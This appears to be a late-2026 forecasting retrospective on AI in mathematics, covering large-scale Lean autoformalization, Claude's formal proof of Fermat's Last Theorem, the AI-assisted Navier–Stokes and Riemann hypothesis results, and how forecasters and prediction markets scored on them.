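Attempts to formalize whole papers are harder to compare with the bet. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system tested on exactly 20 papers, but all of them are in optimization. The system in *Beyond the Library* (2026) formalized the main theorems of seven papers, but for five of them it took results from earlier work as axioms.

In early December 2026 Google DeepMind released a far larger collection. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* cites an outside count of 27,939 papers. If a proof depends on a known theorem that nobody has formalized, the system may add that theorem as an axiom, called a "megatheorem" in the project. The collection shows that autoformalization works on a huge scale, but the count doesn't give the success rate, which the bet depends on.

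Lean has checked all these proofs, but Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* page warns that people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the originals. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026) list this problem first among four challenges for large-scale autoformalization. The software in *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) addresses it by stopping to ask the author whenever a statement has more than one possible reading, because only the author knows which one was meant.

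Blanchet also notes that even carefully proofread papers can have small gaps. If one of the 20 papers has a gap and the AI repairs it, the judges must decide whether the AI has converted the paper's proof or written a new one. If they accept repairs, Marcus will probably lose this item by the end of 2027. His original prediction still holds, since AI cannot yet formalize arbitrary proofs down to the axioms.

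### Was it the route to strong mathematics?

Some of Szegedy's reasoning has held up well. He thought that formalization and proof needed each other, and Arnal and colleagues tested something close to this. They gave 230 theorems with their textbook proofs to GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 6 with one attempt at each and no access to Lean. When it could run Lean, read the errors and revise, it solved 163. Translating in one go mostly failed, as Szegedy expected, but the same direct approach worked well once the model got feedback.

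He was also right that most of the difficulty lies in the background. In GPT-6 Astra's successful solutions, 94% of the proof code was supporting material rather than proofs of the target theorems. But the loop's feared barrier between fields has not appeared. Arnal and colleagues found little sign that models did better in some areas of mathematics than in others.

The prove-or-refute step can be useful even when the original text is wrong. In July 2026, Kevin Buzzard gave an AI-written account of some number theory to a formalization tool from the company Logos. The tool returned a counterexample to one of the account's claims, and the account did contain a mistake that Buzzard had missed. He recalls this in a post that skybrian quotes in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*.

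However, AI did not become strong at mathematics through the full loop. As late as December 2024, *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* described formal methods as "less explored" than training language models on mathematical text. AlphaProof came closest to Szegedy's plan, because it trained on problems that a language model had translated into Lean. But in 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached olympiad gold without a proof assistant, while Harmonic's Aristotle reached that level in Lean.

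*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* attributes much of the recent progress to reinforcement learning on mathematics that a computer can check. This supports the part of Szegedy's argument about automatic feedback. But he wrongly assumed that the feedback had to come from a formal version of the literature. Developers could get a long way by checking only final answers.

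The order of events in 2026 also suggests that autoformalization did not produce a superhuman mathematician. Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, lists that year's best-known AI results and observes that most were "found informally and formalized afterward." In a typical case described by Buzzard, a colleague sent him a 12-page counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck, which Sol had found without autoformalization. Buzzard refused to read AI-generated prose and asked for Lean instead. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line file from Anthropic's Fable, and he needed less than five minutes to satisfy himself that it was right.

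### Superhuman at what?

AI already formalizes much faster than people do. Buzzard wrote that in 2025 formalizing global class field theory, a large body of number theory from the early twentieth century, "seemed like a fantasy." In June 2026 a researcher at OpenAI announced that Sol had formalized some of the theory's hardest theorems as part of a project of 1.2 million lines, written in three weeks. Mathlib had 2.3 million lines after nine years, so Sol wrote about 80 times as many lines per day.

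Lines of code tend to overstate progress, because AI-written Lean is often long and hard to reuse. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results on sphere packing that another team was already working on. That team found that cleaning up the generated code was more trouble than starting again, though it still used AI to help write the replacement.

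For solving problems, the answer changed during 2026. In June, Castelvecchi reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026) that the best model had solved six of ten previously unseen research problems but still fell short of top mathematicians. In August, the essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) judged AI to be "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians." A month later, OpenAI announced solutions to more than 100 open problems, and it released its results in October. Avigad and colleagues sharply criticize the company for how it released them, but say that the release contains "astonishing and important mathematics."

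The Manifold question *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* sets a useful standard, which is whether people would consider a human with the AI's abilities the greatest mathematician of all time, counting only the ability to solve problems, not to choose them. By December 2026 the answer is probably yes, since no person has ever settled so many open questions across so many fields in a few months. The answer would have been no in 2025, and even in June 2026, so "mid-2020s" is slightly too early.

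By a broader standard, AI is not yet a superhuman mathematician. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who suggested the problem behind July's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, told Fortune (2026) that current models supply the "how" without the "why." Avigad and colleagues also found OpenAI's natural-language proof about the Navier–Stokes equations mostly incomprehensible, though the Lean version leaves little doubt that the solution is correct. They add that many of the prose proofs in the October release differ from their formal versions in subtle or significant ways, and OpenAI has retracted some of the results.

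The formal library that Szegedy hoped for is also far from complete. Asher cites an estimate by the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman that formalizing all known mathematics would take about 10 billion lines of Lean, roughly 4,000 times the size of Mathlib.

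## How long was formalizing the great theorems expected to take?

Szegedy's ten-year forecast was about formalization in general. Forecasts for single theorems are easier to judge, because a proof assistant can check whether the work is finished. Before AI, mathematicians expected formalizing a great theorem to take a team many years, and it did. In April 2026, Kevin Buzzard still could not see how anyone would formalize all of Fermat's Last Theorem by 2029. Anthropic's model Claude formalized it in 11 days in August 2026.

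### Twenty work-years for Kepler

The best human benchmark is the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than a grocer's stack of oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998, but their proof relied on three gigabytes of computer code, data and results, and the *Annals of Mathematics* hesitated before accepting it. In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to remove the doubt by producing a formal proof. The University of Pittsburgh's *The Changing Nature of Proof*, from around 2006, gives Hales's estimate as about 20 "work-years", such as ten people working for two years.

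The official account, *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, dates the project's completion to August 10, 2014. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), Hales again estimated the effort at 20 work-years, so the forecast was about right, although the later figure is also an estimate and not a count of hours. The work took eleven and a half calendar years, an average of fewer than two people working full-time.

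Forecasting in person-years made sense because the amount of work depended mainly on the mathematics, while the finishing date depended on how many experts had time to do it. Adding people also created more work. Hales recalled that Flyspeck had to reconcile three subtly different list libraries, which had come with code from three sources. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) gave a proof within a single proof assistant as the ultimate aim, but the finished proof used two.

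Formalizing the background material often took the most work. Buzzard (2026) gave the example of a Riemannian manifold, a curved space on which one can measure lengths and angles, in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, his slides for an April 2026 talk. Defining it for Mathlib took many months of thought, experiment and review. Whoever writes such code at the start of a project also has to keep repairing it until the end, because Lean and Mathlib keep changing and compatibility with older code isn't guaranteed.

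### The last of the hundred theorems

The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk keeps a list of 100 well-known theorems and records which proof assistants have formal proofs of them. Wheeler says people use the list, "rightly or wrongly", to judge proof systems. The list suits forecasters because Wiedijk fixed the targets long before AI could formalize anything.

The list is a poor guide to how much work remains, though, because it includes both the irrationality of the square root of 2, which takes a few lines, and Fermat's Last Theorem. By 2026, 99 of the 100 theorems had been formalized in at least one system, and only Fermat was left. Its formal proof turned out to be more than five times as long as all of Mathlib.

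### Prime numbers and spheres

The first major theorem that AI formalized was the strong prime number theorem. The ordinary version says that the number of primes up to x is close to x / log x when x is large. The strong version uses a more accurate formula and bounds its error. In January 2024, Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich launched a project to formalize it, and after 18 months their volunteers had made only partial progress. In September 2025, Math, Inc. announced that its system Gauss had completed the formalization in about three weeks, in roughly 25,000 lines of Lean. People supplied an outline of the proof in ordinary language and expert guidance along the way.

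In early 2026 Gauss moved on to sphere packing, the Kepler problem in higher dimensions. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal in 2022 for finding the densest packings in 8 and 24 dimensions, the 24-dimensional one with four colleagues. A human team had been formalizing the 8-dimensional proof since 2024. According to Buzzard's slides, Gauss formalized the 24-dimensional proof apparently in one week, with 200,000 lines of code. That week isn't directly comparable to Hales's 20 work-years, because Viazovska's proofs are far shorter than the proof of the Kepler conjecture and don't rely on gigabytes of computation.

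Buzzard also described a project at Meta that formalized a 700-page textbook on algebraic combinatorics. It used 13,000 Claude Opus agents, which wrote 130,000 lines of Lean in a week for about $100,000.

### What Buzzard expected

Experts had long considered Fermat's Last Theorem too big to formalize soon. In June 2023, a user on the forum of the Lean community (2023) reported having suggested to Tao that he could "polish it off" in Lean in two weeks. Commelin said that the suggestion was not helpful in any sense, and Buzzard agreed. Three years later, Claude formalized the theorem in less than two weeks, but the experts were right to dismiss the suggestion because it was about a human mathematician.

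Buzzard wrote his grant proposal that same year. He estimated that the complete proof, including everything it relies on, would fill 2,000 to 3,000 pages, while earlier formalization projects had covered a few hundred pages at most. So he promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. This is roughly like formalizing the two papers that completed the proof in the 1990s, about 150 pages, but not the works they cite. EPSRC, a British public research funder, gave him £1 million for this, and the grant runs until September 2029. A trader on Manifold's *Will we have a formalized proof of the Modularity theorem by 2029-05-01?* quoted Buzzard as suspecting that five years would not be enough to finish the whole proof, though it would make "a big dent".

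In the April 2026 talk, Buzzard was still confident of reaching the 1980s by 2029. He said he "cannot really see a path" to formalizing the rest by then. He added that AI optimists would say it would all be done within a year, and it was done in four months.

Buzzard had considered the optimists' argument, joking that if Meta could formalize 700 pages in a week, he could spend the grant on a cruise around the world, come back in 2028 and have the tools available then formalize the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a week. A Math, Inc. employee had apparently made a similar suggestion in earnest. Buzzard said he had "never stopped laughing" but reserved the right to stop later.

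Buzzard objected that companies had chosen their targets carefully. The prime number theorem, sphere packing and the combinatorics textbook all use objects that Mathlib already contained or that take only a few lines to define. Fermat's Last Theorem is also simple to state, but its proof needs objects such as automorphic forms and Shimura varieties, which Mathlib lacked and which experts would have to plan carefully. When Buzzard asked an AI to define Hilbert modular forms, one of the objects he needed, its first attempt was wrong, its second was less wrong and its third was nearly right, but by then he thought it would be easier to write the definition himself.

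Buzzard set the optimists two challenges that every known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has to meet. The first was to formalize a theorem that Barry Mazur proved in a 150-page paper in 1977, and the second was to define certain spaces whose points represent abelian varieties, the higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. Buzzard gave no probabilities, but his forecast is more useful than most because the challenges show what he thought AI could not yet do.

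### Eleven days in August

Claude's run began on August 7, 2026. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Every such n is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, and a solution for n would also give a solution for that smaller exponent. Fermat himself dealt with 4, so only odd primes p remain. The proof for these goes roughly as follows:

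1. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ. After some tidying up, use the numbers to define the Frey curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), which is an elliptic curve.
2. Mazur's work shows that the symmetries of certain points on this curve do not break down into simpler pieces.
3. The work of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor shows that the curve is modular. This means that counting its points in arithmetic modulo various primes gives the coefficients of a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry.
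4. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then produces another modular form, of a kind so restricted that none exists. So there was no solution in the first place.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents had proved about 2,100 intermediate theorems by the end of the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. On the fifth day they finished the part of Mazur's work that they needed, and on August 17 they finished the whole proof. It uses 29,511 theorems and is about 13 million lines long, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. If Buzzard's page count is right, that is more than 4,000 lines of Lean for every page of mathematics, compared with fewer than 200 for Meta's textbook.

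The people involved wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Anthropic describes their mathematical input as occasional remarks about priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". A general-purpose research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, produced about six billion tokens.

Anthropic's first attempts failed. The agents made early progress but then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then switched to Prove2Me, a platform built by Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng with colleagues at Columbia University. It keeps a graph of which theorems depend on which, so an agent can see what to prove next. It stores each statement separately from its proof and describes it in ordinary language so that other agents can find and reuse it. Before trying to prove a statement, agents usually had other agents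 check that it was true, which caught several false statements early.

Anyone who based a forecast only on how good the models were would have missed the importance of this platform, which let dozens of agents work on the proof in parallel.

The agents also overestimated how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem would take "1–3 weeks". That afternoon they changed this to between a few days and about a week, and they finished at 9:40 the same evening. They had estimated that Ribet's theorem would take months, but proved the case they needed about a week later. They may have been repeating what human mathematicians had written about how long such work takes.

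The table compares the projects. None of the expectations came with a probability.

| Project | Expected | Actual | Lines | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture, 2003–2014 | 20 work-years | About 20 work-years over eleven and a half years | – | Wrote the formal proof |
| Strong prime number theorem, 2025 | No stated date, but volunteers had spent 18 months on it | About three weeks | 25,000 | An outline and expert guidance |
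| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions, 2026 | No stated date | About one week | 200,000 | Earlier work on the 8-dimensional case |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, 2026 | Reduction to the 1980s by 2029, and the rest later | 11 days | 13 million | The goal, some priorities and earlier Lean code |

AI's output had been growing quickly before Fermat. Gauss wrote about 1,200 lines a day for the prime number theorem and about 29,000 a day for sphere packing half a year later, 24 times as many. Another increase of that size would have brought the rate to almost 700,000 lines a day by September 2026. Claude averaged nearly 1.2 million a day in August. This crude calculation would have come closer than Buzzard's careful analysis of the missing definitions, though two projects are too few to establish a trend, and the speed depends on how many agents a company is willing to run.

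### Five years against 11 days

News coverage compared Buzzard's five-year grant with Claude's 11 days, which is misleading because the two covered different work. Claude proved the entire theorem, whereas Buzzard had promised only to reduce it to results known in the 1980s. But the grant also required other work that Claude didn't do.

Buzzard described the difference in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a September 4 blog post published the day Anthropic announced the proof. He had promised to add fundamental objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to create a document that would let people explore a modern version of the proof. Claude followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor, while Buzzard is formalizing a newer route. He doubted that Anthropic would produce the explorable document, because he expected the company to consider the job done.

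Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's code isn't in a form that Mathlib would accept. Even if it were, people would have to review it. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Mathlib has about 3,000 open proposals for changes, more than 600 of them active in the review queue. Mathlib does not currently accept reviews by AI, and its reviewers are reluctant to spend time on AI-generated code because most of what they receive is poor.

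Claude built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and another project, flt-regular. Those files make up fewer than one in 500 of the 60,475 that Ullrich (2026), a Lean developer, counted in the finished proof, but they were disproportionately important. The opening of the proof follows the detailed plan that Buzzard's team had published. Buzzard points out that Claude's main argument works only for primes of 17 and above, and that human mathematicians had already formalized the theorem for a class of primes that includes all the smaller odd ones.

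The costs are even harder to compare. The Next Web calculated that six billion output tokens would cost $300,000 at the list price of Fable 5.1. Anthropic didn't pay that amount, because it ran its own model. The estimate also excludes the text the agents read, the staff and the development of Prove2Me. Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million.

He was enthusiastic all the same, although he had taken the sender for a crank when Anthropic first emailed him about the proof. He had already been 99.9% sure that the proof of Fermat was correct, so he learned almost nothing about the theorem from the result. But he was impressed that AI could formalize thousands of pages of existing mathematics in one go. He expected that AI would soon formalize new research as it appeared and expose arguments that rely on results "known to the experts" but never properly written down.

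### Did Claude meet the challenges?

Claude only partly met Buzzard's first challenge, because it proved Mazur's theorem only in the special cases needed for Fermat's Last Theorem. Restrictions like this were common. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the papers it was based on, and found that some intermediate theorems apply only to Frey curves and others use different definitions from the papers.

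For example, Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define a modular elliptic curve geometrically. Claude's definition requires only a modular form whose coefficients match the counts of points on the curve. That is enough for Fermat's Last Theorem, but the geometric version would require another theorem connecting the two definitions, and Asher did not find one in the code. He found no mathematical error, but he checked only selected parts.

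These shortcuts may explain why the missing definitions delayed Claude less than Buzzard had expected. A library needs general definitions, which take months to design, but a single proof can use narrower ones as long as they lead to the right final statement. Buzzard was probably right about how hard it is to write good definitions for Mathlib, but a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem didn't require all of them.

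### Could a bug have fooled Lean?

Nobody can read 13 million lines, so confidence in the proof depends on the software that checked it. Buzzard compiled the code himself, which took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib on a machine with 96 processor cores. He then ran Comparator, which confirmed that the code proves the intended theorem. Anthropic also verified the proof with a second independent checker, nanoda. The Next Web reports that Buzzard had an AI agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected the roughly 100 lines it returned and found them harmless.

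In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits reported a bug that let Lean accept a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only a few lines long. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the bug was in a function that extracts part of a text string. When the requested position was extremely distant, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole original string. Together, the two results prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from that contradiction.

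The bug doesn't affect Claude's proof. The trick works only in proofs that rely on the result of running compiled code, which Lean lists as an extra axiom. Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The bug was not in Lean's kernel, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days.

### What the markets were pricing

Traders on Manifold had considered a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fairly likely, but not so soon. In May 2025, traders in the market *Which theorems will be formally proven in Lean* put the chance of one by the end of 2028 at 34%. Their estimate had risen to 78% by October, after the olympiad gold medals and the announcement of Gauss, but was down to 63% in April 2026, the month of Buzzard's talk. At that time they thought a Lean proof of the Four Color Theorem, which had been formalized in Rocq two decades earlier, was more likely, at 71%.

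A price of 63% scores −0.7 bits if the question resolves yes, and 34% scores −1.6. These are respectable scores for a proof that arrived more than two years before the deadline, but they give little evidence of whether traders expected it in 2026. The market was also tiny, with 10 traders in May 2025 and 22 in April 2026, so one person could have moved the price a lot. To resolve yes, it requires a proof in Lean's main library or in a public repository that the Lean community has accepted. Buzzard's checks might count as acceptance, but no resolution is known.

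Another question, Manifold's *Will Fermat's last theorem proof be completely formalized in Lean in 2026?*, stood at 9% in May, down from 11% in March. But it resolves yes only if the proof is merged into Mathlib by December 31. In January a trader had asked whether a finished proof might exist without being merged. Buzzard answered that this was "almost certainly what will happen, at least initially", because a project's basic results often go into Mathlib while its main theorem does not. The question's creator agreed that the terms didn't match what people wanted to know, but kept them out of fairness to those who had already bet. Claude finished the proof four months before the deadline, but the question will probably still resolve no, rewarding traders who may have been entirely wrong about AI.

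Forecasters were more confident about formalization in general. In December 2024, 127 forecasters gave a median 85% chance of success before 2030 on Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs*. Gary Marcus had said this task would remain out of reach. The mean was only 75%, so a minority must have been much more doubtful. Manifold traders had been less confident about the near future. In September 2024, they gave a 15% chance that AI would turn recent mathematical results into formal proofs by 2025, according to a list of related questions on *When will LLMs be able to generate formal proof for sudoku solver?*

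After Claude's proof, Bailey (2026) wrote in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* that researchers had not expected a formal proof in the foreseeable future. That fits Buzzard's April talk better than it fits the markets. Lance Fortnow, by contrast, wrote on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) that the proof "hardly caused a stir". It competed for attention with news of AI proving new theorems, including the result on the Navier–Stokes equations a few days later.

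Forecasters are still betting on the full modularity theorem, which says that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. Wiles needed it only for a class called semistable curves, and Claude proved only what Fermat required. On Manifold, the probability that someone will formalize the full theorem by May 2029 rose from 59% in September 2024 to 65% in July 2025 and 74% in October 2025. Any public proof counts, in any proof assistant, so unlike the question about Fermat in 2026, this one doesn't depend on Mathlib's reviewers.

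## When did forecasting platforms expect AI to prove famous open problems?

Forecasters expected AI to take much longer to prove open problems than to formalize known proofs, as Claude did with Fermat's Last Theorem. In November 2025, the Metaculus median for the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics, was December 2059. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof made with Claude. OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem ten weeks earlier. Few of the platforms' questions about such problems can resolve yet, because most require more than a correct proof.

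### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, chose seven famous problems and offered $1 million for each. Grigori Perelman solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2003. Of the other six, forecasters have argued most about these:

- The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread.
- The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.
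- P versus NP asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.

The remaining three are the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills mass gap.

*Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), posted on Metaculus in August 2020, covers the next solution, whenever it comes. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024) is stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof. The table gives forecasts from these two questions and others that Metaculus listed beside them.

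| Event | Date of forecast | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI "operating independently" solves one | January 2025 | December 2033 | 14 |
| The same | July 2025 | July 2036 | 16 |
| The same | November 2025 | June 2035 | 20 |
| Anyone solves the next one | November 2025 | September 2031 | 61 |
| AI solves the next one | November 2025 | 38% | 230 |
| Anyone settles the Riemann hypothesis | November 2025 | December 2059 | 21 |
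| Anyone settles P versus NP | November 2025 | September 2072 | 21 |

The 61 forecasters put the middle half of their probability for the next solution between October 2028 and February 2036. They therefore gave less than a 25% chance to a solution by September 2026, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. If isinlor's question resolves yes on that proof, the 38% forecast scores −1.4 bits.

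The forecast date for an independent AI moved later by two and a half years during the first half of 2025, while AI was improving quickly. There were so few forecasters that two newcomers could have caused this. The question's range also begins in 2030, so forecasters could not give 2026 and 2029 separate probabilities. In July 2025, Metaculus showed a 28% probability for all dates before 2030. If an AI met the terms before 2030, that forecast would score −1.8 bits, which is better than the median of 2036 suggests.

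Forecasters did well on a short-range question. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked about the period before July 2025, and the median forecast from 73 people was 1%. Manifold traders bet on nearly the same event, and their market correctly resolved no. But the description in Manifold's *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems* listed "the Diophantine Equation" in place of P versus NP, so traders could have disputed the resolution if an AI had settled P versus NP that spring.

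Manifold's longer-range prices were inconsistent. In July 2025, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31%, with 173 traders, while *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* had a combined 55% on the years 2025 to 2029, with 46 traders. Someone who bought "yes" in the first market for 31 and bet against those years in the second for 45 would have paid 76 for a near-certain 100. The return was only about 6% a year in play money, so few traders had a reason to close the gap.

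### Navier–Stokes

Clay's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem contains four statements, and proving any one of them solves it. Under statements A and B, a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever. Under C and D, some smooth starting flow and smooth outside force lead to a breakdown.

OpenAI proved C and D by showing that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can develop a singularity in finite time. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for some 88 hours in early September 2026. They produced around 130 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as Claude needed for Fermat's Last Theorem. OpenAI spent another 17 hours putting the proof into Lean and checking it.

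Clay's terms allow a smooth force in statements C and D, so The Next Web was mistaken to doubt that a flow under an outside force meets them. The Next Web also inferred from OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize that the company had doubts too, but that is weak evidence because Clay doesn't accept claims from anyone.

The dispute over credit is harder to settle. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted about his related work with Alpöge, which built on a program started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. He also described dealings with OpenAI and questioned whether the company had pursued directions derived from his unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denied. The company later credited Buckmaster and Alpöge for concurrent work on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and offered to recognize their priority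 in a joint announcement. The Next Web thought a company would be unlikely to make that offer if the allegation were baseless, but a company that had reached similar results independently might also make it.

Lean can show who had a finished proof first, but not where an idea came from. Lance Fortnow observed in a post on the blog Computational Complexity that both sides were using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up readably. Buckmaster held back one result because the Lean check hadn't finished.

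### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood cases, every input that makes the zeta function zero lies on a single line. This conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, is equivalent to the claim that the error in the strong prime number theorem's estimate of the number of primes up to x never grows much faster than √x.

Metaculus's projected date was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and had moved to about 2035 just before the announcement, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mowshowitz calls it slightly unfair to treat these as live predictions, because many members don't update their forecasts. He assumes the crowd's real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, "but not anything like 2026."

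Forecasters had public signs of progress. In the summer, Anthropic described asking an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it, but raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American reported that the model had quickly stopped working on the hypothesis itself, which most serious mathematicians considered a waste of time to attempt. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of results, including two proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros only beyond a certain distance from the line. A forecaster who read about the summer attempt could reasonably have concluded that the full problem was still far off, but that conclusion was much harder to defend after the October results.

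Alpöge had the proof on November 16 and published it on November 20. In between, some people at Anthropic knew the answer while Metaculus still forecast 2035. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that he released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no full proof in prose, because Claude's attempts at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean code proves a stronger result, the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

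Mathematicians had long known how to prove a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One such proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses functions that are zero many times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this. According to the note, Alpöge had found a simplified setting that combined two ideas, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then suggested imitating the repeated zeros with a very long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line." His timeline of the advances starts with an OpenAI announcement on October 6 and covers 41 days.

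Lean users checked the code within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code compiles, proves exactly the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, and passes several independent checkers. Two of the checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. This addresses most of the concern about bugs like the one Trail of Bits found in September. The communities congratulated Alpöge and did not mention Claude.

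Some forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis turned out well. The 63 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* collectively gave a 92% chance that any proof by 2100 would show the hypothesis to be true. In March 2026, traders on Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* gave OpenAI only a 3% chance. They were right that OpenAI wouldn't be first, though the low figure probably reflected doubt that anyone would find a proof so soon.

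### Claude's own forecast

Claude made the worst-scoring forecast of the proof. In an exchange posted by the forecaster Peter Wildeford and reproduced by Mowshowitz, Claude gave the proof a 0.05% chance within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated." That forecast scores −11 bits, twice the penalty superforecasters received for their forecast of olympiad gold.

Claude's estimate was far too low, even for a window of only 40 days and even for someone who trusted the slow Metaculus forecast. If the chance of a proof had been the same every day, with even odds of a proof by the middle of 2035, the chance of one in a 40-day window would have been almost 0.9%. That is about 17 times Claude's estimate and above the level that Claude dismissed.

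When Claude reviewed its reasoning, it identified a bigger mistake: it had not treated the question as evidence. People are more likely to ask about a sudden proof of the Riemann hypothesis when one has just appeared. If a proof makes them a hundred times more likely to ask, a starting estimate of 0.05% should rise to almost 5%.

### The rush into P versus NP

Attention immediately turned to P versus NP. On Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money on predictions, the price of a contract on the problem being resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. After Alpöge's four days of silence, traders had reason to think that an AI company might already know something. The writer Patrick McKenzie, whose post Mowshowitz quotes, stayed out of the market partly because he didn't think he had better rumors than the buyers.

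Traders also had mathematical news to consider. Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) reports that AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The hypothesis is stronger than the claim that P and NP differ, so the two could still differ even if it is false, and most researchers think they do. But Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, said that computer scientists should now give "a little more weight" to the possibility that they are equal.

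Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, although he also thought the old price of 5% had been too low. He had no strong opinion on the new price for 2028. He objected most clearly to the 16% chance of a verified answer before 2027, which was only 37 days away. He also thought the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 made no sense and were too low. A 16% chance before 2027 and a 50% chance before 2028 imply about a 40% chance during 2027 if there is no earlier answer. If 2028 were just as promising, the price for an answer before 2029 should have been about 70%.

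Under Fortnow's post in September, readers had discussed whether P versus NP would be solved the way Navier–Stokes was. Fortnow replied that the proof would have to be surprising because the usual tools won't work. One commenter argued that thousands of agents can explore a path once people have found it, as people had for Navier–Stokes, but that nobody had made significant progress toward P versus NP in 40 years. The Riemann proof weakens this argument, because few mathematicians saw a path to that proof either. But Alpöge supplied part of one, and no comparable starting point for P versus NP is publicly known.

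Manifold traders had taken a longer view. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will AI resolve P vs NP by 2050?* stood at 45%.

### What counts as a solution by AI

The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs fare differently under the conditions that question writers chose.

| Condition | Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | Riemann (Alpöge and Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is public, with strong evidence that it is correct | Met | Met |
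| AI supplied a key part | Met | Met |
| AI worked independently | Disputable | Not met |
| A peer-reviewed journal has published the proof | Not known to be met | Not met |
| Clay has awarded the prize | December 2028 at the earliest | December 2028 at the earliest |

Metaculus' phrase "operating independently" rules out the Riemann proof on any natural reading, since Alpöge spent months working with Claude and chose the direction. The Navier–Stokes result is less clear. TechSpot reports that groups of agents pursued different lines of reasoning while OpenAI's researchers carried useful ideas between them. A judge could count that as human help, or could decide that the agents worked independently because they had all the ideas.

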